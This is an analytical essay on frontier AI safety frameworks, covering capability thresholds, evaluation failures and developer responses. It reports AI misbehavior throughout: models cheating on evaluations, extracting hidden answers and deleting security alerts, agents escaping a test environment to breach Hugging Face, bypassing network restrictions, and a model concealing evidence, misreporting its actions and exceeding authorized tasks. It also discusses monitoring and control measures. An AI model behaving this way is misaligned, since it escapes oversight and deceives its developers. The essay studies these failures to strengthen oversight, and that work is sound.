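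The article also argues that no international limit on self-improvement would be verifiable, because a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. This claim is probably too strong for large pretraining runs, which Kimpson and colleagues could usually detect from simulated power use. It is more convincing for reinforcement learning, much of which is ordinary inference. The article makes a useful comparison with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. An AI agreement designed the same way would limit large pretraining runs but not the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress.

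### Firm rules and discretion

Under a firm rule, the developer stops if a model scores 47 or more. Under discretion with published criteria, a person or committee decides whether the risk is acceptable and has to explain the decision. Anthropic has moved steadily towards discretion. In 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It now recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk, but it doesn't list required controls.

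Discretion is useful when nobody knows the important inputs, because a decision-maker can take account of a new training method, an odd test result or a rival's announcement that whoever wrote a fixed rule never imagined. But uncertainty also makes discretion easier to misuse, because outsiders can't tell an honest judgment from a convenient one. In the earlier example with a trigger of 47.0, 19 out of 20 models stopped at exactly that score would have stayed below the danger level until the next test if they had continued. A committee that could waive the rule would therefore nearly always have a plausible case for doing so, and its waivers would usually turn out well, which would make the next one easier to grant.

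Karnofsky suggested in 2024 that critics of early frameworks should worry less about their lack of rigor and more about how often companies revise them, and whether companies list the open questions and eventually resolve them. Anthropic revises its framework often, but this is reassuring only if readers can tell whether a change reflects new knowledge or a threshold that has become inconvenient. The changelog helps, although the rewrite in version 3.0 was too extensive for a simple comparison.

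The commitment can still rely on judgment while making the outcome firm. The developer could be required to stop automatically at the trigger, while an outside body with access to its compute records decided whether it could continue. That body would publish its reasons, and each permission would expire after a fixed amount of further growth in effective compute. The developer could still argue that the test was wrong, but it would have to remain stopped while doing so.

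The same approach would improve a condition about rivals. In its policy, the company could define a significant lead in months, state how confident it has to be, and specify what it will assume about a competitor that discloses nothing. Anthropic's policy leaves all of this to judgment. If the policy presumed a lead until an outside reviewer had seen credible evidence of a close rival, the company would have a reason to look for that evidence and show it to the reviewer. But the company would sometimes delay unnecessarily and lose ground to a competitor it had underestimated, so a company is unlikely to accept this presumption unless its main competitors are bound by it too.

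## Recognising that a threshold has failed

A developer can keep every promise in its framework and still miss a dangerous model, because the promises take effect only once someone finds that the model has reached a certain capability level. The test may be too easy, or the finding may come too late. A threshold has failed if a model could be at the danger level without triggering the promised response, or if the response no longer follows from the rule. One cause is a forecast based on misjudged compute, but the failures below can happen even when everyone knows the training compute exactly.

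### A test that runs out of difficult tasks

METR estimates a model's time horizon by running it six times on each task and fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human expert needs. For more capable models, the estimate depends more on the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. With 31 tasks, a success rate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Adding runs reduces this error less than adding tasks, because a model often passes or fails the same task every time.

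On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Seven weeks later, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depends mostly on how METR scores such attempts.

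| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

All three ways of scoring attempts that involve cheating have flaws. The usual method, counting them as failures, underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a bug as equivalent to days of engineering. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

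METR considered none of the three values robust. In November 2025 it had used 20 hours as a low-risk limit, but the range it can measure reliably now ends below that. Sol would be below the limit on the usual scoring and far above it on the other two. Even on the usual scoring, the interval includes 20 hours.

How cheating is scored should also depend on which danger the threshold covers. A model that gets an answer by exploiting a bug hasn't shown that it can do research, but it has shown some skill at attacking computer systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes an earlier model that found a key in a log during a network exercise, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and completed the task. OpenAI had not intended this shortcut, but it treats it as realistic attacking skill. A rule isn't fully pre-committed if the developer can decide how to score cheating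 after seeing the results.

Errors near the ceiling can also make a model look too capable. In March, METR (2026) warned that uncertainty about how long tasks take people probably inflates the time horizons of the best models. Using one approach, METR estimated that a correction would lower them by about 30 percent, but it couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent. A 30 percent reduction would lower Sol's time horizon from 11.3 hours to about 8. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) had already advised against caring whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

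Pass-or-fail tests have a more obvious ceiling. OpenAI's Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test couldn't show the upper limit of its ability. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the material in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. The new test showed some difference between models, but 20 tasks are too few to measure that difference precisely.

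A new test also needs a new trigger level. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compared seven models on METR's old and new task sets. On average, a doubling of the time horizon on the old set corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A developer that kept the same trigger in hours when it switched tests would therefore have unintentionally changed the rule.

METR's problem came from too few long tasks and too much cheating, not from hidden inputs. Hidden inputs became important afterwards, when METR relied partly on the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that Sol did not reach OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. An outsider who falls back on a trend has to assume that compute for the new model did not grow unusually fast and that methods did not improve unusually fast.

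### Results that neither show nor exclude the capability

Tests usually don't measure the real danger directly, so a high score may not show whether a model has the dangerous capability. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly applied the safeguards despite this uncertainty.

| Date | Model | Level the developer assumed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, for weapons of mass destruction | Clearly better than the previous model on key tests |
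| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, for biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High, for biology and chemistry | The same |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, for cyberattacks | Passed all three warning tests |
| August 2026 | Astra | Critical, for cyberattacks | Strong early results; confirmed in September |

ASL-3 is a set of safeguards meant to stop sophisticated attackers other than governments. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed it. Anthropic explained in its report that it could not rule out the need because the model outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user, and with GPT-5 a month later.

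OpenAI's cybersecurity tests for GPT-5.3-Codex can produce this kind of result. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required attackers to find advanced flaws, carry out an attack from start to finish, and operate consistently. It uses one benchmark for each of these three skills and sets a "canary threshold" on each. It considers passing all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests leave out much of what protects a real target, such as defenders who might notice and interrupt the attack.

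Tests of this kind can rule out a capability but can't confirm it. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 30 percent chance of having the capability. Every model with the capability passes the test, and so do 40 percent of models without it. If the model fails, the chance drops to zero, but if it passes, the chance rises only to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40), or 52 percent. A harder test would help, but someone has to build it before the next model arrives.

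When a developer acts as if a model had reached a threshold, whether the rule has worked depends on what the developer wrote beforehand. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex comes close to a working rule. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of three benchmarks, this one passed them all, and OpenAI applied the safeguards. The security company Irregular tested the model on multi-stage attacks using CyScenarioBench, and the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI kept the High rating, though it could have used that result as an excuse to drop it.

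However, OpenAI partly changed the measure for this release by adding four scenarios to its test of complete attacks. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8 of the 11 older scenarios and none of the new ones, so its score fell from 73 to 53 percent. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 91 to 80 percent. Harder scenarios are useful, but if the pass mark stays the same, they make the threshold harder to reach.

Anthropic's policy at the time also covered ambiguous results. It required the safeguards if the company couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. But in its announcement, Anthropic also described its decision to apply them as proactive and the policy as allowing extra caution. Whether the safeguards were required or voluntary matters because Anthropic said it might remove them if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Under the policy, a model just below the threshold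 should keep them.

Judgment played a larger part with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI described its decision as precautionary, and Keren Gu, a safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the company had activated safeguards without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully guide a novice. NTI's *Risky Business* praises this as a practice for other developers to follow. Acting early is safer than waiting for proof, but having done so once doesn't oblige OpenAI to do it again, when the safeguards may be more expensive.

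Astra shows the benefit of acting early. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said preliminary tests and expert assessments meant it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Further tests confirmed that level 25 days later. Because OpenAI hadn't waited for confirmation, stricter controls were already in place for some of the work by then.

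Developers have not always resolved doubt on the side of caution, as Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 and entry-level research showed. The precautionary decisions mostly concerned safeguards the companies had already built or nearly finished. A firmer rule would apply the same presumption to every threshold. It would state which results can rule out the capability and require the developer to respond whenever it lacked them.

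Treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold may also differ from finding that it has. A reader commenting on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether the provisional wording meant that Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment. A rule can remove the difference by giving a provisional classification all the consequences of a confirmed one.

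Hidden compute has little to do with ambiguous results. Even if OpenAI had published the exact training compute of GPT-5.3-Codex, nobody would have known whether the model could defeat an alert defender.

### Discovering the crossing afterwards

A test may produce a clear result only after the model is in use. Astra is a mild but confirmed case. When OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, it also paused internal activities with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Some work with the model had therefore begun under weaker controls than a Critical model needed.

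The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, may be a more serious case. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a locked-down test environment and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had rated Sol High under its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the hack until a week after it happened.

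The outside experts whom Nolan quoted all thought that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. A model is at that level if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

- find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, based his view on a plain reading of the text. He added that the wording was vague enough to dispute, because "all severity levels" might require flaws that give deeper control of a computer than those used in the breach. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

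In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which means it had not given the unreleased model that rating. Its evidence for Astra included an attack that escaped from a web browser and ran commands on the computer, and another that turned an ordinary user account into full control of a hardened operating system. These attacks show what OpenAI accepts as proof, and an outside investigator with the technical details of the July breach could judge it by the same standard.

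Some of the warning signs had appeared before July. METR's evaluation in June found that Sol exploited weaknesses in test environments. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such overt behavior, because this suggested OpenAI would also catch something worse. That is less reassuring given that OpenAI missed a breach for a week. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI later extended its monitoring beyond high-risk internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning to more of its models' work with tools, so some of that work had evidently received less attention before.

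Even a developer that keeps perfectly to its test schedule can be late to discover that a model has crossed the threshold. If it tests every six months and the model is equally likely to cross on any day, the crossing will come an average of three months before the next test. If the test takes another two weeks, then at 35-fold annual growth, effective compute will have risen almost threefold between the crossing and the result.

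When an incident or a user's achievement goes beyond what the developer's latest assessment implied was possible, it is a sign that a capability was discovered late. Anyone who notices this should work out when the model first had the capability, since earlier versions may have it too. Hidden growth in compute can keep people from noticing that a new test is due, but there is no public evidence that compute was the problem in the Hugging Face case. The public didn't know what the unreleased model could do, and for a week OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done.

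### Testing a weaker system than people use

A test can measure the right capability early enough and still give too low a score if the evaluator holds the model back. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.3-Codex on difficult cyber tasks, the model was still finding new results after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. An evaluator who stopped the same model after an hour would have measured a much lower capability.

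Irregular's tests of the same model show other ways a model can get a low score. The company allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and tried to bring out the model's best performance. The model sometimes disobeyed instructions by asking for hints or giving up, and Irregular had to tell it to continue. An evaluator that stopped there would have recorded those attempts as failures.

The software around the model probably mattered as well. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own coding tool, but used different software for the older GPT-5.2-thinking. The older model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks and 80 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, while the newer one scored 86 and 72 percent. The newer model did better on OpenAI's own scenarios, solving 10 of the 11 older ones, while GPT-5.2-thinking solved 7. The challenges differed, so software may not explain the whole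 reversal. But when a newer and generally stronger model does worse, the evaluator should test both models in both setups before drawing conclusions about their abilities.

Refusals can also hide a capability. On one set of questions about the practical skills needed to make biological weapons, GPT-5.2-thinking refused to answer 30 percent of the time, and OpenAI attributes an apparent dip in its score to this. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts every refusal as a correct answer. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of the questions and gets 80 percent of those right. Its score is 56 percent if refusals count as wrong, and 86 percent under OpenAI's method. The model's true ability is probably between the two, and a cautious rule should use the higher figure.

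Testing a model with hints can show how much of a task it still can't do alone. One of OpenAI's scenarios required the model to find a modified program, work out how it functioned and use it to take over a server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses they needed, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without this help. Testing without hints would not have shown that the earlier models could already do most of the task.

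Models may also recognize a test and behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from the version with special access for security work, which is less restricted than the default product. Testing this version is the cautious choice and avoids a common mistake, because attackers may get around the default product's restrictions or steal the weights.

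Here a hidden input causes the failure directly, because the evaluator can't know how much inference compute a determined user will buy or which tools they will add. The clearest sign is a score that is still rising when the budget runs out. OpenAI had already assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level for cyberattacks, so CAISI's finding did not change that rating. The finding was more relevant to another part of OpenAI's framework, which depended on whether the model could work on its own for long periods.

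### Wording that allows another reading

GPT-5.3-Codex also shows how a developer can acknowledge that a model has reached a capability level without providing every safeguard that readers expected. OpenAI's framework appeared to require protection against misaligned behavior, such as deception or sabotage, whenever the company made large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyberattacks. In the model's system card, OpenAI said it had recently realized that this wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require the protection only if the model could also act independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and concluded that the requirement did not apply.

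The Midas Project alleged that this broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and the allegation remains unproven.

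OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that is good at hacking but can't pursue a goal for long is less likely to sabotage its developer successfully. But the extra condition made the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which nobody could measure well. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for it, and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench and on the judgment of its own experts.

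OpenAI also treats two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways in the system card. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model fell short on long-range autonomy, which it couldn't measure robustly either. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says the cyber results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reports CAISI's finding of progress over tens of hours. This evidence doesn't prove that the model had enough autonomy to be dangerous, but it would have been enough to require the safeguards if OpenAI had applied the same presumption to autonomy as it did to cyberattacks.

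More than six months earlier, the forum post *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the July 2025 release, had called the capabilities that trigger misalignment safeguards ambiguous and pointed out that OpenAI didn't seem to measure autonomy. OpenAI could have clarified the text before a decision about a model depended on it. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the episode as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with a release. A clarification that first appears alongside the decision it affects is a clear sign of this failure, though one disputed case can't establish a motive.

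The Hugging Face breach revived the dispute. The models involved had reportedly operated independently for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards should have applied even on OpenAI's reading.

One proposed remedy is the retroactive if-then commitment. Its supporters want developers to act as if they had made the promise a careful person would have made several years ago, before anyone had grown used to current models. Someone writing in 2020, for example, might have called for a pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive behavior. Current models have done this, or come close. Since nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate, supporters want companies to pause until safety researchers agree on some and the companies have put them in place. Nearly meeting the condition would also trigger a pause, because the purpose is to respond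 to potential as well as proven danger.

Changes to a threshold can each look reasonable on their own but together remove most of the rule. The proposal helps people notice this by having them judge the changes from an earlier point of view. It also deals with the excuse that a model fell slightly short of the threshold's exact wording.

The main weakness of writing a 2020 rule today is hindsight, because people already know which milestones models have reached and can choose conditions that produce the answer they want. Someone writing in 2020 might have chosen other conditions that turned out to be harmless, such as a high score on a university exam. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment described commitments that a developer accepts in advance and can prepare for, but no developer can prepare for a retroactive one. A pause that lasts until researchers agree might also never end.

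A narrower version avoids most of these problems. A developer could check each model's results against every earlier version of its own framework and publish any case where an older version would have required more. The older versions are real promises, and nobody can reword them with hindsight. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the comparison would have shown the original sentence about High cyber capability alongside OpenAI's new reading of it. OpenAI could still argue that the old rule was mistaken, but it would have to do so publicly.

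The dispute was about what a sentence meant and who had to prove that a condition applied. Hidden inputs played no part in this failure, and the dispute would have been the same if OpenAI had disclosed all its compute.

### Telling the failures apart

The failures can occur together, as they did with GPT-5.3-Codex, so finding one is not a reason to stop looking for more. The last column shows the check most likely to distinguish each failure from the others.

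| Failure | Sign | Documented case | Role of hidden inputs | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test no longer separates levels | Perfect scores, very wide intervals, or results that depend on how evaluators score cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | No part in the cause, but they weaken any trend used instead | Whether the test has enough tasks above the trigger level |
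| Result neither shows nor excludes the capability | The developer "cannot rule out" a level | Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, Astra | Little or none | Whether the text already said what to do in case of doubt |
| Crossing discovered late | An incident shows an ability that the last assessment had implied was out of reach | Astra's internal use; possibly the Hugging Face breach | Can conceal that a test is due; no evidence that compute did so here | When the model first had the capability, and who was using it |
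| Tested system weaker than the one in use | Scores still rising at the limit, or a newer model doing worse than an older one | GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress after 50 million tokens | Cause the failure, mainly through inference compute and tools | Whether more compute, other software or hints change the result |
| Wording reinterpreted | A clarification appears together with the decision it affects | Misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | None | What the earlier text would have required |

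## Choosing a response after a threshold has failed

A developer that discovers that a threshold has failed usually has to act before it knows what went wrong. It may not know how capable the model is, whether earlier versions had the same ability, or how little extra compute a user would need to elicit it. The table lists seven possible responses, roughly from least to most burdensome.

| Response | What the developer learns | Main cost | What it cannot undo | What should end it |
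|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest with more elicitation | Whether the old score was too low | Evaluators' time and inference compute | Anything people or agents have already done with the model | A fixed date, or a score that stops rising |
| Act as if the model had reached the danger level | How well the safeguards work, but little about the model | Monitoring, security and blocked legitimate work | Earlier use under weaker controls | A result that the rule named in advance as enough to exclude the capability |
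| Restrict access | What trusted users can do with the capability | Lost sales, and defenders who go without | Knowledge that users already have | Evidence that determined attackers fail |
| Hold a release | Results of longer tests in a closed setting | Delayed revenue | Danger from theft or internal use | A pass on the tests that caused the hold |
| Pause part of training | What the training environment allowed | Idle chips and lost time | What agents did outside the environment | Repairs that someone outside the training team has checked |
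| Delay the next run | Better forecasts, if the developer uses the time for them | Ground lost to competitors | Danger from existing models | Completion of a list of safeguards fixed at the start |
| Rewrite the rule | Which part of the rule was wrong | Trust, and comparability with older results | Decisions under the old rule | A trial of the new text on earlier models |

The order of responses can vary, because treating a model as if it had reached the danger level is a small burden when the developer has already built the safeguards and a large one when it would have to invent them.

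### Retests, precautions and held releases

The developer can work out beforehand how large a retest has to be. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute, then

budget increase that reaches the trigger = 10^((trigger level − score) ÷ gain per tenfold increase)

Suppose a model scores 45 and the trigger is 47. If extra inference compute adds 6.3 points per tenfold increase, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam, roughly doubling the budget is enough to reach the trigger. If it adds only 1 point per tenfold increase, as it did on SWE-Bench Pro, the model would need 100 times the budget. One retest at ten times the original budget would usually show which case applies.

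Acting as if a model had reached the danger level takes ongoing resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rare estimate of how much. Since August, detectors have examined the internal activity of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol at every token during reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could therefore do only about 83 percent as much of that work as before.

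Restricting access and holding a release do nothing about the dangers a model already poses inside the company, such as theft, escape from a test or its use to speed up AI research. Anthropic therefore needed more than one response this autumn. It paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one, The Straits Times reported. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the release hold lasts until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. This condition fits the reason for the hold, but it includes no number, so only Anthropic can say when it has been met.

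### Two questions before choosing

The choice depends mainly on whether the developer can learn the hidden input quickly and whether continuing is reversible.

"Quickly" means before the developer's next irreversible step. The developer needs only enough information to tell whether the input is above or below the break-even value.

Developers can easily overestimate how reversible training is. Deleting a set of weights and returning to an earlier one doesn't retrieve a stolen copy, repair a system that an agent has broken into, or remove the model's contributions to other models and software. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and stopping them did not undo the breach.

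| | Continuing is reversible | Continuing is not reversible |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can learn the input quickly | Continue in isolation and retest by a deadline | Stop the irreversible part and retest |
| The developer can't learn it quickly | Act as if the model had reached the danger level, and continue only in steps that can be rolled back | Pause the training concerned or delay the next run |

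In practice, the developer can follow these steps:

1. Within hours, stop whatever it can't take back, such as internet access for agents, a planned release or the use of the model to build its successor.
2. Write down which input is in doubt and its break-even value.
3. If tests or records can settle the question by a set date, wait for them and loosen nothing in the meantime.
4. If they can't, assume a value on the dangerous side of break-even and apply the response that the rule prescribes for it.
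5. If the existing safeguards would be inadequate at that value, keep the training paused until better ones are working.
6. Repair the rule afterwards, with the tested model still subject to the old one.

A developer can also use the earlier costs F, for stopping needlessly, and L, for continuing wrongly, to work out the most it should pay for an answer at step 3. If p is the probability that the model would pass the danger level, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and continuing has an expected cost of p × L. A perfectly reliable test would avoid the smaller of the two, so an answer is worth at most that amount.

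Suppose p is 20 percent, F is $100 million and L is $10 billion. Stopping then costs $80 million on average and continuing costs $2 billion, so the test is worth up to $80 million. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so the developer could wait about 16 days before the idle chips cost more than the test is worth. A larger L would not lengthen the wait, because the developer would already stop without the test, and the test's only value is the chance to restart sooner.

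### OpenAI's response in August

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI dealt first with the risks that could not be reversed. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and tested them with simulated attacks. It kept its largest planned frontier run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to check its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

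OpenAI's response was close to the sequence. It couldn't quickly establish what its agents might do, and continuing with the same access to tools could have harmed other companies. The small runs were a sensible way to gather evidence if the small models behaved like the large one. However, OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its framework allowed development to continue with adequate safeguards, but OpenAI reported the restart, the rating and its own verdict on the safeguards in the same post. An outside reviewer could have checked the safeguards before the restart.

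Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as perhaps the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The breach, which did not involve Astra, was also a reason for the slowdown.

### The limited release of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the Critical rating, but restricted its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to let more defenders use these abilities later through its Daybreak Blue program. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to security.

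In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the restrictions, Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of requests, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once 59 percent of the time. The real figure could be much lower, because Astra also has classifiers and account monitoring, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. Refusals alone fall well short of Karnofsky's standard that a determined user should reliably fail.

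OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby systems when their assigned task was extremely hard. Without the production safeguards, Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks through the software supply chain in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings can be right because the situations differed. But a developer that releases a model partly because it behaved well in one test should say which contrary findings would make it restrict access again. OpenAI can still restrict access to Astra because it hosts the model itself, but it can't take back any software flaws that users have already found.

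### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training to work offline got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

The alert met OpenAI's August target of 30 minutes. The same rules require staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively identify a highest-priority alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert had that priority, they should have stopped the run roughly two hours sooner. Faster detection is of limited use if people still take hours to act, so a rule should set deadlines for both the alert and the stop.

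OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) attributes the pause to the chatbot incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for government data, though they collected only public information.

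It was reasonable for OpenAI to pause so broadly, because a gap in shared network controls may affect every model that uses them, and OpenAI was still reviewing what its agents had done. But stopping evaluations prevents a developer from learning what its models can do. After the July breach, OpenAI had moved safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first. That is the right order for any broad pause, because the developer needs those results to decide when to resume.

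OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Naming the repairs and the tests they had to pass would have been more informative. By the end of November, Diario TI had reported that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a High rating for self-improvement, so OpenAI had evidently resumed at least some evaluations.

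### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after disclosing the chatbot incident, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the incident, because of internal test results. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of its actions, and exceeded its authorized tasks without asking.

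The model had not crossed a new capability threshold. According to Mint, OpenAI had made it less likely to give up on difficult tasks and had to weigh that persistence against unsafe behavior. A capability test could have scored the extra persistence purely as an improvement. A framework that uses only capability thresholds therefore gives a developer no reason to stop such a model, so it also needs a limit on unsafe behavior.

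OpenAI gave up relatively little with this decision because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. According to thezvi, OpenAI also hoped to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning, which would let it keep the result of pretraining. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

If OpenAI reuses the base model to train several replacements, each one is another chance for an unsafe version to pass the tests by luck. Suppose an unsafe version has a 10 percent chance of doing so. If OpenAI trains five such versions and their results are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will pass. OpenAI should therefore report how many versions it tested and keep some of the tests out of training.

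### Anthropic's delayed run

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was dissatisfied with its progress in January.

By 30 November, Anthropic had used part of the time to fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. It was moving more than 100 others. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic also began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, while smaller research projects continued.

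Delaying a run is the most reversible way to respond to doubts about the next model, because there are no new weights to steal and no new agents to contain. A delay doesn't address existing models. It can also make an old capability forecast too low, because research continues during the delay. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of progress makes the same training compute about 13 percent more effective. Anthropic should therefore repeat its forecast in January instead of relying on one from November.

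The delay is better described as extra time to build safeguards than as a step in the decision sequence, because Anthropic has not named a failed threshold or a hidden input as the reason for it. The condition for ending it should therefore be a list of safeguards, but Anthropic has promised only to judge whether its progress is satisfactory.

### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

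Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it may use the model for security and alignment work after approving it for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait for much more capable models, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

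The effect depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose the next stage of research takes 90 days with the old model. The table shows how long that stage would take if researchers used the old model during the wait and the new one afterwards.

| Waiting period | New model works twice as fast | New model works ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 days | 9 days |
| 14 days | 52 days | 22 days |
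| 60 days | 75 days | 63 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic's wait adds only a week with a twofold speed-up, but more than doubles the time for the stage with a tenfold one. A fixed wait therefore slows development most when AI accelerates research most. The developer doesn't need to measure the acceleration first, so the wait is useful when the hidden input is AI's contribution to research. However, if even the old model could finish the stage within 14 days, the wait would no longer limit the pace.

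The fourteen-day wait also gives people time to study the new model. That is enough for many of the tests described earlier, though not for a long laboratory trial. Amodei admits it is much shorter than the wait he proposes that the law require, and he describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

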